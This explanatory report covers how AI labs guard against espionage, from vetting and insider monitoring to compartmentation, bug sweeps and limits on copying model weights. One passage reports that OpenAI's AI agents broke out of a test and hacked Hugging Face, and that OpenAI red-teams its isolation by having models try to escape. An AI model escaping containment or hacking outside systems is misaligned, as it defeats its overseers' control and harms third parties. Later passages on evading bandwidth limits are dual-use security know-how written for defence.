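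The best account of what employers did is Kolodny, Elias and Palmer's *Nvidia, Amazon temporarily close Dubai offices, Google employees stranded amid US-Iran war*, which covers the first days of March, before the Guard's warnings. Nvidia temporarily closed its Dubai offices and had employees there work remotely. Jensen Huang wrote to all staff that a crisis team was working around the clock and affected employees and their immediate families were safe. Nvidia had about 6,000 employees in Israel alone. Amazon told all its corporate employees in the Middle East to work remotely, and Snap did the same at its four offices in the region.

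Google had held a sales conference in Dubai the week before. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and unnamed sources said dozens of Google employees could not leave. Google said most of them were based in the region, and that it had safety measures in place and had advised staff to follow local authorities' guidance. A company that had asked beforehand how staff would leave if the airport closed might have held the conference somewhere else, although few would have expected a war that week.

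Working from home keeps staff out of a building that may be hit, but they are still in the same city. It also moves confidential work from a guarded office into flats, which the security rules are supposed to prevent. The company should accept that risk because people's lives matter more than its secrets, but it can limit what staff can access until the office reopens.

Data centres are harder to evacuate than offices. Amazon's instruction covered corporate employees, but technicians cannot replace broken machines from home. If staff flee, fewer people remain to guard the hardware. A company that keeps model weights there should be able to erase them from another country. It should also decide in advance who can order an evacuation, because technicians might otherwise stay too long if nobody has told them they may leave.

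### Detention and stalking

British government guidance, *Overseas travel advice* (2020), states that employers have a duty of care towards people who travel for work. The threats travellers face include arrest and exit bans, which are official orders that stop a person from leaving a country. Someone under an exit ban may keep her phone and hotel room, and may learn of the order only when she tries to board her flight. Officials can then question her repeatedly without jailing her.

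An employer cannot overrule such an order, but it can prepare for one by finding a local lawyer before the trip and agreeing who will call the family. It should also cut off the employee's access to its systems as soon as it hears of the problem, and tell her in advance that it will. She can then truthfully tell her questioners that she can no longer open anything. They can still ask what she remembers, so people who know the most valuable methods should probably not travel to countries where a ban is a realistic risk.

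The FBI advises travellers who are arrested to ask the authorities to notify their embassy. It also warns against accepting packages or letters for someone else. In one case, a stranger handed an American a letter and ran away when the American tried to give it back. National security officers visited the American that evening and reprimanded him for taking it. The FBI does not explain who the stranger was.

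Stalking can happen close to home. The Palantir employee whom a man allegedly followed in September was right to drive to a police station, because driving home would have shown him where she lived. The FBI recommends remembering what a follower looks like and reporting them promptly. The *Smart Traveller* booklet advised people to vary their daily routine, which is difficult for parents who take their children to school.

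Some of the danger comes from people with no link to a foreign state. In April 2026, according to World Journal, a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Two days later, two other people fired shots outside the house. Prosecutors charged all three, who have pleaded not guilty. Hiding badges and wearing plain clothes may protect staff better against angry strangers like these than against trained spies. Guards are expensive, and Anthropic's $2.7 million is too little to guard thousands of employees, so most of it probably protects a few senior people.

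### Why staff break the rules

Many of these precautions are inconvenient. The University of Bath's *Overseas business travel* requires staff to request a device for a higher-risk trip at least three weeks ahead. Queen Mary asks for ten working days' notice. Imperial College London's *Advice for keeping your data secure when travelling abroad* describes a pilot loan service with limited capacity. AI companies have more money than universities and can keep loan laptops ready. If they do not, an engineer who has to visit a customer at short notice will take her usual laptop.

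Employees also find ways around a device that is too restricted to work on. If the loaner can't open the slides, the traveller may email them to her personal account and open them on her own phone. The company then has less control over the file than if she had brought her normal laptop, and doesn't know it. Security staff can find many of these problems by trying to do a day's work on the loaner before they hand it out.

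Advice can also be too broad to follow. People go to industry events largely to meet strangers, so telling recruiters or researchers to avoid strangers would defeat the purpose of attending. A narrower rule, such as "Don't discuss unpublished work with people you have just met", is easier to follow and protects more. Frequent reminders may help at first, but staff can learn to ignore a Slack message they have seen many times.

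Embarrassment is probably the most damaging problem, because it delays the report that would limit the harm. An employee who was told not to drink alone in hotel bars and then meets a woman in one has to admit he broke a rule to report her. If he is married and slept with her, he has even more reason to say nothing. The FBI warns that such an encounter can lead to a raid on the hotel room, photographs and blackmail. The blackmail works only while he fears his employer or his wife more than he fears the blackmailer.

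A company can't do much about an employee's marriage, but it can promise not to punish anyone who reports an approach quickly, even if the approach began with the employee breaking a rule. It would have to keep that promise in awkward cases, such as when a senior researcher gave something away before realising what was happening. If it dismissed him, colleagues would soon hear, and the next person approached would keep quiet.

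### Should companies keep single men at home?

Some companies have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad, according to a New York Times report cited by IANS. The companies considered these men potentially vulnerable to honey traps, according to Key4biz. Neither IANS nor Key4biz names the companies or reports that any of them adopted the idea.

The proposal has some logic. According to World Journal, experts told the San Francisco Standard that foreign operatives are typically attractive young women who exploit men's weaknesses. A single man travelling alone may also have more free evenings and fewer reasons to refuse an invitation.

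The policy would very likely be illegal in the United States. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits sex discrimination in the terms and conditions of employment, and California law also covers marital status. The law makes an exception when a job requires a person of one sex, but courts read it narrowly. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled against Johnson Controls, a battery maker that had barred fertile women from jobs involving lead, even though the company wanted to protect any children they might have. An AI company would find it hard to argue that only women and married men can present a paper. It also could not dismiss a missed conference as trivial, since researchers build their reputations and find their next jobs at conferences.

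The policy would also exclude the wrong people. A married man is easier to blackmail because he has more to lose from exposure. Holden Triplett, the former FBI official, described the typical target as a man in his forties or fifties who feels flattered when a much younger woman approaches him, and many men of that age are married. In OpenAI's training story about the diplomat, the spies also tried a young man, and women can be targets too. The Google engineer who reported a suspicious woman met her in New York, so a ban on foreign travel would not have prevented the meeting.

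Taking trips away from single men because the company considers them weak could also discourage reporting. A single man who has just had a strange encounter abroad would have a good reason not to mention it. The company would need to keep track of who is single, and employees who wanted to travel would have an incentive to lie about it.

Sending people in pairs would address the same worry without asking about anyone's private life. A colleague's presence makes a slow seduction harder, and the colleague can say if something seems odd. But the company has to buy an extra ticket, and the two colleagues may not want to spend every evening together. Triplett's cheaper suggestion is that a man in this situation ask himself honestly how likely it is that the woman is interested in him.

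## How do companies vet and monitor staff, and does it catch spies?

Loaner laptops and travel briefings help loyal employees keep secrets from outsiders. They don't protect against an employee who already works for a foreign state, or who agrees to after several years in the job. To find such people, companies vet applicants and monitor employees. These methods catch some thieves, mostly careless ones, and can throw suspicion on many more innocent people.

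### Checks before hiring

A basic background check verifies an applicant's identity, education and work history. The company compares identity documents with the applicant in person, confirms degrees with universities and calls former employers, preferably on numbers it found itself. A spy who uses his real name and has had a real career passes as easily as an honest applicant.

A lab worried about espionage also looks for foreign ties the applicant left out, such as a university post, a stake in a company or a contract with a state talent programme. Finding these ties means searching company registers and research papers in other languages, which few hiring departments can do. Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and applicants by June 2024, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Saxena for the news site Asia Financial. The newspaper's sources worked directly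 with the companies, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*.

Some companies buy this kind of search from specialists. Strider, the private intelligence firm, collects data on how foreign agencies approach companies, including through talent programmes, and uses it to flag people for further screening. A flag can have an innocent explanation, because a researcher who once took Chinese state money may just have worked at a Chinese university. One security analyst told the Financial Times that merely keeping ties to certain countries could leave a person open to exploitation. That is true, but screening for such ties would flag almost every immigrant from those countries.

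Accounts conflict on how strictly AI labs vet staff. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, says the labs do very little security vetting, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times its vetting is strict. Coxon went through both companies' hiring, so he knows what they asked him, but he may not know what they looked up. Anthropic may also have added checks since it hired him.

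Even strict vetting would probably have missed the two best-known insiders. Google hired Linwei Ding about three years before he discussed a job with a Chinese start-up. Abdulrahman Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty to bugging OpenAI, had lived in the United States for many years.

### Applicants under false names

Constantin quotes the securities filing for Anthropic's 2026 share offering, in which the company wrote that it had been, and expected to continue to be, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* presents this only as something bad actors could try. Anthropic's wording is stronger, probably deliberately, since investors can sue a company for describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. But Anthropic doesn't say in that sentence how many such people applied, who sent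 them or whether it hired any.

North Korea is the best-documented source of such applicants. Lyngaas (2025) reports in *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms* that North Korean workers have for years taken remote jobs at American companies under fraudulent identities and sent their pay home. The founder of one Californian cryptocurrency start-up paid an engineer tens of thousands of dollars before learning from the FBI that the engineer was North Korean.

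Pondurance, a security vendor, describes how the scheme usually works. The applicant uses a stolen or invented identity, often claims to have graduated recently to explain a short work history, and wants a fully remote job. He hides his face behind a video filter or has someone else do the interview. Once hired, he can control the company's laptop from abroad while an accomplice keeps it running at home in the United States, so his logins appear American. His salary passes through intermediaries in other countries.

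A company can prevent much of this by making new employees collect their laptops in person and comparing their faces with a recording of the interview. This is easy for a lab whose staff work in an office in San Francisco, and harder for one that hires contractors around the world. These checks would not stop a state that can send someone with a genuine passport and a good degree.

North Korean operatives have also posed as employers. In November 2025 the security firm Validin found a fake recruitment site whose listings included a product manager job connected with Anthropic's model Claude. Applicants who ran what looked like a coding test would have given the operatives access to their computers. Validin's chief executive, Kenneth Kinion, told CNN he knew of no victims.

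Many people who apply for a job at one lab already work at another, and some would take the hiring test on their work laptop. Kinion pointed out that they would hesitate to report anything suspicious because their employer would learn that they were looking for another job. A promise not to punish people who report a suspicious approach should therefore also cover job hunting.

### Watching staff at work

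Aviv Nahum, whose start-up Above Security sells software for detecting insider risk, told the Wall Street Journal that companies have traditionally verified a person's identity and then trusted what they did afterward. Mint reports that this approach can miss someone who turns against the company later. Nahum has a financial interest in this view, but Ding's case supports it.

Monitoring software records which files each account opens, copies and sends, and compares this with the usual behaviour of the same person or of others in the same job. An engineer who normally opens 40 documents a week will stand out if he opens 4,000. Data loss prevention software looks only for confidential files leaving the company. Both are harder to run at an AI lab than at a bank, because researchers have good reasons to move enormous files, and an AI agent working through an employee's account may open thousands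 of documents in a few minutes.

Google began to investigate Ding only after he uploaded files to a second personal account while in China, according to SentinelOne's *Malicious Insider Threat to Strategic Enterprises*. He had arrived there on 29 October 2023, but Google did not notice until 8 December. It left his access in place and locked his laptop 27 days after the investigation began, three days after he had handed in his notice. SentinelOne sells security software, but its timeline follows the prosecutors' account. Investigators sometimes leave a suspect's access open to avoid alerting him, but they then have to watch him closely enough to stop further theft.

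An automated comparison of door records and logins could have revealed that a colleague was scanning Ding's badge for him. If an engineer's account is in use in Beijing an hour after his badge opened a door in California, someone else is using either the account or the badge. Many companies keep the two sets of records in separate departments and don't compare them until an investigation has started.

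A company can also require staff to declare outside jobs, then search business registers and conference programmes for undeclared ones. Ding was already leaving Google when it discovered that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing.

Colleagues may notice things software cannot, such as a sudden interest in another team's project. In spring 2025 Anthropic announced that it would teach employees about insider risk and reward them for reporting risks internally, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. It was also introducing several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role. Permissions also help with monitoring, because an attempt to open a forbidden file is a clearer warning than opening an unusual number of permitted ones. Rewards for reporting need some care, because reports based on prejudice, such as suspicion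 of foreign accents, would do little to help the company find spies.

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, told Axios in 2024 that such insiders are hard to catch unless employees are always on camera or are checked by guards whenever they leave. Neither measure would detect information an employee had memorized.

### Former spies in the security team

The labs are hiring people from intelligence agencies to interpret the alerts. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff, according to Constantin, who cites the Financial Times.

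Demand for corporate security specialists exceeds supply. In *Help wanted*, a Reuters story published by The Straits Times, specialist recruiter Kathy Lavinder said top corporate security chiefs can earn $1 million to $4 million a year, depending on stock awards. OpenAI was advertising for a senior security investigator and listed counterintelligence as a key skill.

Former intelligence officers know how recruitment works from the recruiter's side. A computer specialist investigating an unusual download may ask which files the employee took, while a former officer may also ask who paid for the employee's last holiday. But former officers no longer have most of their old powers. A company can't tap an employee's home phone, and federal law bars most private employers from giving staff lie-detector tests. A career in intelligence doesn't guarantee loyalty either, as the case of Kevin Mallory,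 the convicted former CIA officer, shows.

ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print advanced chips, has defended itself against spies for longer than most AI labs. It has set up an "Intelligence Fusion Centre" and is looking for an intelligence officer in Taiwan with at least ten years of counterintelligence experience. An analyst at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies called it one of the more sophisticated companies on security risk. But in 2023 ASML acknowledged that an employee had stolen chip secrets. According to Saxena, the theft was for the Chinese company Huawei. Outsiders cannot tell whether ASML's newer defences have stopped anyone since.

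Security teams also have trouble monitoring executives, who employ them and know the company's plans best. "Security teams don't have a veto," Lavinder said. Jensen Huang, for example, did not tell Nvidia's board about his relationship with Alice Huang. Aernout Reijmer, ASML's former security chief, estimated that 90 percent of companies completely ignore the risk of an executive falling for a spy.

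### Why most people flagged would be innocent

Spies are presumably rare, even at a company that several governments want to penetrate, so any test for them is less useful than it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 5,000 employees and five are spies. Anthropic is about this size, with a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Suppose also that the company's test flags 90 percent of spies and one percent of everyone else, which is probably better than any real test.

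On average, the test flags 4.5 of the five spies and about 50 of the 4,995 innocent employees. Only about 8 percent of the roughly 54 people flagged are spies, but a manager who hears that an employee failed a "90 percent accurate" test may wrongly think the employee is probably guilty.

The test is still useful. An employee picked at random has a 0.1 percent chance of being a spy, and a flag makes that about 80 times more likely. Investigators can also look into 54 people one at a time, which they could not do with 5,000. A flag justifies discreet enquiries, but it is far too weak a reason to dismiss anyone.

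A second test can help a great deal if it is as good as the first and independent of it. The tests are independent if, among spies and among innocent people, knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. The company then has to choose whether to investigate only people who fail both tests or anyone who fails either.

| Whom the company investigates | Innocent people | Spies | Share who are spies | Spies missed |
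|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who fails the first test | 50 | 4.5 | 8% | 0.5 |
| Only those who fail both tests | 0.5 | 4.05 | 89% | 0.95 |
| Anyone who fails either test | 99 | 4.95 | 5% | 0.05 |

If the company investigates only people flagged by both tests, nearly nine in ten of those it investigates are spies, but it misses about one spy in five. If it investigates anyone flagged by either test, it misses almost no spies but investigates roughly 100 innocent people.

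Real tests are rarely independent. Suppose the first looks for unusual foreign travel and the second for frequent foreign contacts. An engineer who visits her parents in Shanghai every spring may fail both for the same innocent reason. If the second test flags half of the innocent people who failed the first, rather than one percent of them, about 25 innocent people stay on the list and the share of spies falls from 89 percent to 14 percent. An investigator who knows the first result may also read an ambiguous second result as a sign of guilt. And a spy trained to avoid failing one test can probably avoid failing the other, so flagging anyone who fails either test would catch fewer extra spies than the table suggests.

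Monitoring also repeats the test, so false alarms accumulate. If a random one percent of innocent employees set off a false alarm each month, about 570 of them will have done so at least once by the end of a year. A company that keeps old alerts on file could come to regard about a ninth of its staff as slightly suspicious.

Nobody outside the labs knows how often their monitoring raises false alarms or misses spies, and the labs may not know either. A company can count false alarms by investigating its alerts, but it learns of a spy it missed only if he is exposed some other way. It can roughly estimate how often it would miss a theft by staging some and seeing whether anyone notices. SentinelOne's advisory group did this in 2022 with a company that was leaving Russia. It tested more than 100 insider scenarios and found the company's detection and response mostly inadequate. The test covered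 only one unnamed company, and the group sells advice on such problems, but any lab could run the same exercise.

### The dispute over nationality

Some American politicians want to screen staff by nationality. In January 2026 eleven senators asked the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the government's national laboratories. They argued that Chinese law obliges citizens to support the country's intelligence work, that Beijing intimidates people abroad, and that the energy department could not properly vet so many applicants. About 3,200 Chinese nationals received clearance to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*.

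The senators were not writing about companies, but others have proposed similar measures for AI labs. Coxon wants mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring limits like those in the aerospace industry. *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question* (2026), a column in Splice Today, argues that American companies should rely more on American-born talent and that a leading Chinese lab would never let an American engineer sit beside its chief scientist.

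Foreign governments have power over their citizens and over relatives who still live at home. But a legal duty that applies to every Chinese citizen doesn't help a company work out which of them is a spy. Governments can also still put pressure on people through their relatives after they change citizenship, so a naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai is about as exposed as a colleague on a work visa.

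Nationality would be a much weaker test, as the illustrative company shows. Suppose that 1,500 of its 5,000 employees are Chinese citizens and that all five spies are among them, which is the best case for this test. Treating every Chinese citizen as a suspect would catch all five, but only one in every 300 people flagged would be a spy, compared with one in twelve for the test based on behaviour.

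Excluding these researchers would also deprive the labs of a lot of talent. Researchers from China made up 38 percent of top AI researchers working in the United States, and Americans 37 percent, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo cited in Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*. The article also claims that nearly 40 percent of the labs' employees are Chinese, but these figures don't show that because they cover top researchers across the country. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that pushing Chinese talent out could waste the American lead.

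Dismissing Chinese researchers who already work at a lab could be worse than not hiring them, because they would leave knowing its methods and many would find their best offers in China. A lab that did this to stop a few possible spies might give Chinese companies more know-how than the spies would have taken. In a related argument about government research grants, the Federation of American Scientists says that a scientist rejected on security grounds still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere.

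Critics of screening by nationality can also cite the failure of the China Initiative, which began in 2018. Under it, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). Some academics fear a repeat now that the Pentagon plans to use AI to check the Chinese ties of professors it funds. The software may get the timing or nature of a research partnership wrong. David Cattler, a former head of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, said such tools are very good at finding patterns in large datasets, but that human analysts have to judge context and intent.

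Spies can come from any country, including the one they spy on. Mallory, for example, was American. The Splice Today column opens with Eileen Wang, a California mayor who agreed to plead guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China. California mayors must be US citizens, so a ban on foreign employees would not have covered someone like her.

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, proposes staying open by default and applying targeted safeguards in clearly defined sensitive areas. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* similarly argues for vetting people without excluding them. An AI lab should apply this approach by basing its checks on the job. Anyone who can copy the model weights, wherever they were born, should have to answer detailed questions about outside income, foreign funding and pressure on relatives.

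### What American law allows

Title VII, which would probably forbid a travel ban on single men, also prohibits discrimination by national origin. A lab can't reject a naturalised American because she was born in China, or adopt the columnist's preference for the American-born. The law makes an exception for jobs where a statute or presidential order imposes national security requirements, such as a clearance, but few jobs at an AI company have such requirements.

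US immigration law forbids employers from rejecting US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. This protection does not cover engineers on temporary work visas, though other civil rights laws may protect them.

US export law requires companies to treat some foreign employees differently. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A company may need a licence before showing such material to a Chinese engineer on a work visa. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum, and it doesn't justify hiring only Americans. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had wrongly cited export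 law to turn away refugees and people with asylum. The department dropped the case in 2025.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a partial reprint of the Just Security article, but it could impose similar ones on future models.

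The article also describes a problem that would remain even without such an order. A model's answers can contain controlled information, especially when staff test whether an unreleased model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. A foreign employee who runs such a test might receive information the company needed a licence to show him. The article calls for the government to publish clear rules for vetting these employees. A presidential memorandum from June already allows agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting.

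### Monitoring and whistleblowers

Monitoring software can flag whistleblowers as well as thieves. An employee who gathers evidence that her company is ignoring a danger will open files outside her usual work, copy some of them and contact a lawyer or a journalist. She may also have quarrelled with her manager. An insider-risk team could easily mistake her for a spy, and executives who dislike her message would have a motive to encourage the mistake.

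Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had taken worries about security to top executives and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security, according to The Indian Express. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He has said the memo was part of the reason, which the company denies.

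People silenced by monitoring are hard to count because they don't appear in news stories. The five who spoke to Reuters did so anonymously, so they may have feared being identified. This silence could harm security as well as safety, since an employee who distrusts the insider-risk team is less likely to report being approached by a stranger at the gym.

A 2016 federal law protects whistleblowers who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not cover leaks to a newspaper. Since January 2026, California has barred frontier developers from retaliating against employees in safety roles who report a catastrophic danger, and has required the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would also protect people who report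 security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology.

These rules mostly help after an employee has spoken. They don't prevent her employer from working out who she is, and an anonymous channel does little to hide her identity if the company logs every keystroke on the laptop she uses to reach it. A company could run the channel through an outside firm and tell staff to use their own devices. It could also require someone outside her chain of command to approve any search of her messages. If it recorded investigators' searches, a board committee or an auditor could check whether managers had used the system to identify a critic.

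A spy might pose as a whistleblower to use these protections as cover. The company can limit that risk by protecting complaints and their supporting documents while keeping strict alarms on the model's weights. A regulator may need to see a safety report or an executive's email, but almost never needs a copy of the model.

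## How much can one employee or one stolen laptop reach?

Vetting and monitoring will miss some spies, so a company also has to limit how much any one account can reach. The same limits protect it when somebody steals an honest employee's laptop. A thief who takes a locked laptop with an encrypted disk gets little beyond the hardware. If the laptop is unlocked and logged in, the thief can reach whatever its owner could until the company cuts off the account.

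### Dividing up the work

Compartmentation means dividing information and spaces so that each person can reach only what their work needs. OpenAI's version is called "information tenting". Only people the company has formally "read in" to a project may see or discuss it, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, which draws on a 2025 Financial Times report.

Limiting who can open a project's files makes it less likely that a spy can reach them. In the earlier invented company of 3,000 people, where one employee in a thousand secretly works for a foreign state, the chance of at least one spy was about 95 percent. If only 50 of those people can open the project's files, the chance that one of them is a spy is about 5 percent. The real chance would be higher, because a foreign service would try hardest to recruit those 50.

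The tents frustrated some OpenAI teams and slowed collaboration, City AM reports. Someone can spend a month on a problem that another team has already solved, without either team finding out. Mistakes may also survive longer because fewer people see each piece of work.

Compartments also leak when people discuss a restricted project in an unrestricted chat channel. In 2023 an intruder broke into OpenAI's systems and stole information about GPT-4. The company said he got no further than Slack channels that all staff could read. If those channels contained details of GPT-4, any employee's account could have exposed them. In late October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. According to Reuters, Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

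OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. Fixing access controls late takes engineers away from other projects. In August, the executive in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to one person who spoke to Reuters.

### Restricted rooms and hidden microphones

OpenAI also divides its offices. It has "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and its private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules, according to Constantin, who summarises a later Financial Times report. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that is closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper relied on an unnamed person familiar with each company's plans, but hundreds of people use these buildings and could contradict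 the details.

Meta's rule for vice-presidents is good because senior people tend to accumulate access as they are promoted, and few of them need to see a research team's whiteboards.

A turnstile admits one person per badge, so a stranger can't follow an employee in. It doesn't check who is holding the badge, which is how a colleague at Google could badge in for Linwei Ding while he was in China. A fingerprint reader would have prevented that, and Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that OpenAI has installed some. Neither device protects against an employee who is authorized to enter the building.

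Abdulrahman Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to bugging an OpenAI conference room. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that only executives and their assistants could book the room, and that prosecutors say he had no authority to enter it. Even when only some staff can book a room, anyone already on that floor can walk in unless the door has its own lock.

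The room had no camera in late September, though cameras nearby filmed Alfozan. OpenAI had installed one inside by early October. This was reasonable while it was trying to catch someone, but a permanent camera in a room full of secrets gives spies another device to hack. A camera in the corridor, pointed at the door, would show who went in without capturing the slides.

Technicians sweeping for listening devices usually scan for radio signals, pass a detector over walls and furniture to find electronic parts even when they are switched off, and search behind objects by hand. The hand search is the cheapest method and would often work best against a recorder like the one at OpenAI. Prosecutors describe a small circuit board with a microphone, a model that sells for $24 on Amazon. A radio scan may miss a recorder that saves to a memory card, because it need not transmit anything, and if it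 is on the back of a television, the detector may not distinguish it from the television's own electronics.

OpenAI found the device during a routine check, according to Antena 3. Frequent checks limit how long a bug can record. If guards check a room every two weeks, a recorder planted on a random day will run for about a week on average. Looking behind a television takes a minute, so guards could do that daily and do the full sweep, which needs specialists and an empty room, once a month. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would start sweeping its offices too.

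Sweeps miss a recorder that somebody carries in and out in a pocket. To stop that, a company has to make everyone leave phones and other electronics outside the room. Executives who expect to be reachable at all times will probably dislike this rule strongly.

### Login keys and second signatures

A hardware-bound login key is a small device, or a chip inside a laptop, that stores a secret number and does not let it be copied out. When an employee logs in, the company's server sends a random challenge, the key signs it using the secret, and the server checks the signature. If a spy lures her to a fake login page, he may get her password, but he can't copy the secret, and her key will not produce a signature that works for the real site.

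Since 1 September, OpenAI has required a hardware-backed passkey from individual outside security researchers who want to use its most powerful models for cyber work, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The rule suggests OpenAI trusts the method, but it covers customers and doesn't show how many of OpenAI's own staff have to use one.

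These keys are little trouble for researchers unless they lose one. Yubico, which makes the keys, sells a pair for OpenAI's users, and one of the two is designed to stay plugged into the laptop, which is convenient but risky. If an employee leaves it there, a thief who takes the laptop also gets the key, and then only the laptop's lock and the key's PIN, if it has one, protect the employee's account.

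Login keys do not stop an insider, who already has a valid one. Two-person approval is meant to address this. An engineer who wants to copy model weights has to file a request and give a reason, and a second authorised person has to approve it. The system then grants access for a limited time and records both names. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it requires two people to authorise access to its weights. In 2024, OpenAI described an internal system that can require more than one approval for access to sensitive resources.

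With the same invented numbers as before, the chance that at least two of the 50 people with access are spies is only about 0.1 percent. But one spy doesn't need another if his colleagues approve requests without reading them, which is likely if they get forty a day or if the request arrives at two in the morning while a product is down. A lab should therefore require a second signature only for rare and dangerous actions, such as copying weights or switching off an alarm. The rule also has to cover the administrators who run the approval system, since otherwise one of them could approve his own requests.

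### Fewer copies on more isolated machines

A thief needs to reach only the least protected copy of a model's weights, so RAND's 2024 study on securing them recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely watched systems. Researchers can still send work to a model on those systems and get results back, but they can't copy the weights. This is slower than having the model on their own machines, and some experiments need direct access to the weights.

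A company that serves customers on several continents can't keep just one copy of the weights, because it needs one in each data centre that serves them, plus backups. OpenAI says that its large shared code repository does not contain the weights, so an ordinary programmer's account at least does not give direct access to them.

Companies can limit access further by keeping sensitive work on separate machines. OpenAI moved sensitive projects, including its o1 reasoning model, to isolated, offline computers, City AM reports. A thief can't log in to an offline computer remotely or get its files by stealing a researcher's everyday laptop. But the researcher has to work on two machines and can't look up an error message or download missing software on the offline one.

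OpenAI has since gone much further, though in response to its own AI agents, which broke out of a test in July and hacked another company, Hugging Face. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses network and cloud perimeters to cut off the whole cluster, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that taking over one running program on OpenAI's research systems should no longer be enough to reach the internet or the internal network. OpenAI tests this by having teams of its strongest models try to get out.

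OpenAI built these barriers to keep models in, but a human thief who gets into the cluster has to send the weights out through them too. His one advantage over the models is that he may have permission to change the settings, or may be able to bribe someone who does.

### How long it takes to send a model

Some systems have to stay connected, but a company can still limit how fast data leaves them. A model is a huge file, so a slow connection should give defenders time to notice a theft. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting the speed of outgoing data where it keeps its weights. OpenAI requires approval for external connections by default, according to Wilkins.

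A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make it up, would take up 1.05 terabytes if each parameter took one byte. Recorded speech can be much smaller. Prosecutors say that Alfozan had more than 160 hours of it on his laptop, according to Antena 3's account of a Financial Times report on the court filings. Speech is easy to understand when compressed to 32 kilobits a second, and 160 hours at that rate would take up 2.3 gigabytes. A transcript would take up about 9 megabytes if people spoke at 150 words a minute.

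| What the thief sends | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1.05 terabytes | 23 hours | 97 days |
| 160 hours of compressed speech | 2.3 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| Transcript of the speech | 9 megabytes | Under 1 second | 70 seconds |

Over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits a second, a thief could start copying the model on Saturday morning and have all of it before anyone came to work on Monday. At one megabit a second, the theft would take more than three months, and he would have to go unnoticed the whole time.

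The limit protects recorded conversations far less than it protects the weights. The weights take up about 450 times as much space, so even under a limit strict enough to make them take a year to upload, the recordings would take only 19 hours. The compression rate doesn't change this much. The chatbot questions in Alfozan's case included one about saving "compressed WAV recordings", according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. If the real files were four times as large as assumed here, they would take 20 hours instead of five to upload at one megabit per second. A training method that fits into a few sentences would upload in a fraction of a second.

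In the case itself, a limit on OpenAI's network might not have mattered, because the recorder had a memory card that someone could carry out of the building in a pocket.

The theft could also take less than 97 days. A thief could store each parameter in half a byte, which usually makes a model only slightly worse, and finish in 49 days. If the limit applied to each connection instead of the total, he could open ten connections and copy the full file in under ten days. He could also copy the file onto a portable drive if the company allowed them. And slowing the transfer only helps if somebody is watching for it, because otherwise the thief can simply wait three months.

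A limit is hardest to apply to the machines that answer customers, because their job is to send out data. If they send 100 million answers a day of about 2,000 bytes each, they send 200 gigabytes a day, an average of 18.5 megabits a second. A limit of one megabit a second would shut down the product. A thief who disguised the weights as one percent of that traffic would need about a year and a half to steal them, which is slow enough to protect most models, but at ten percent he would need less than two months.

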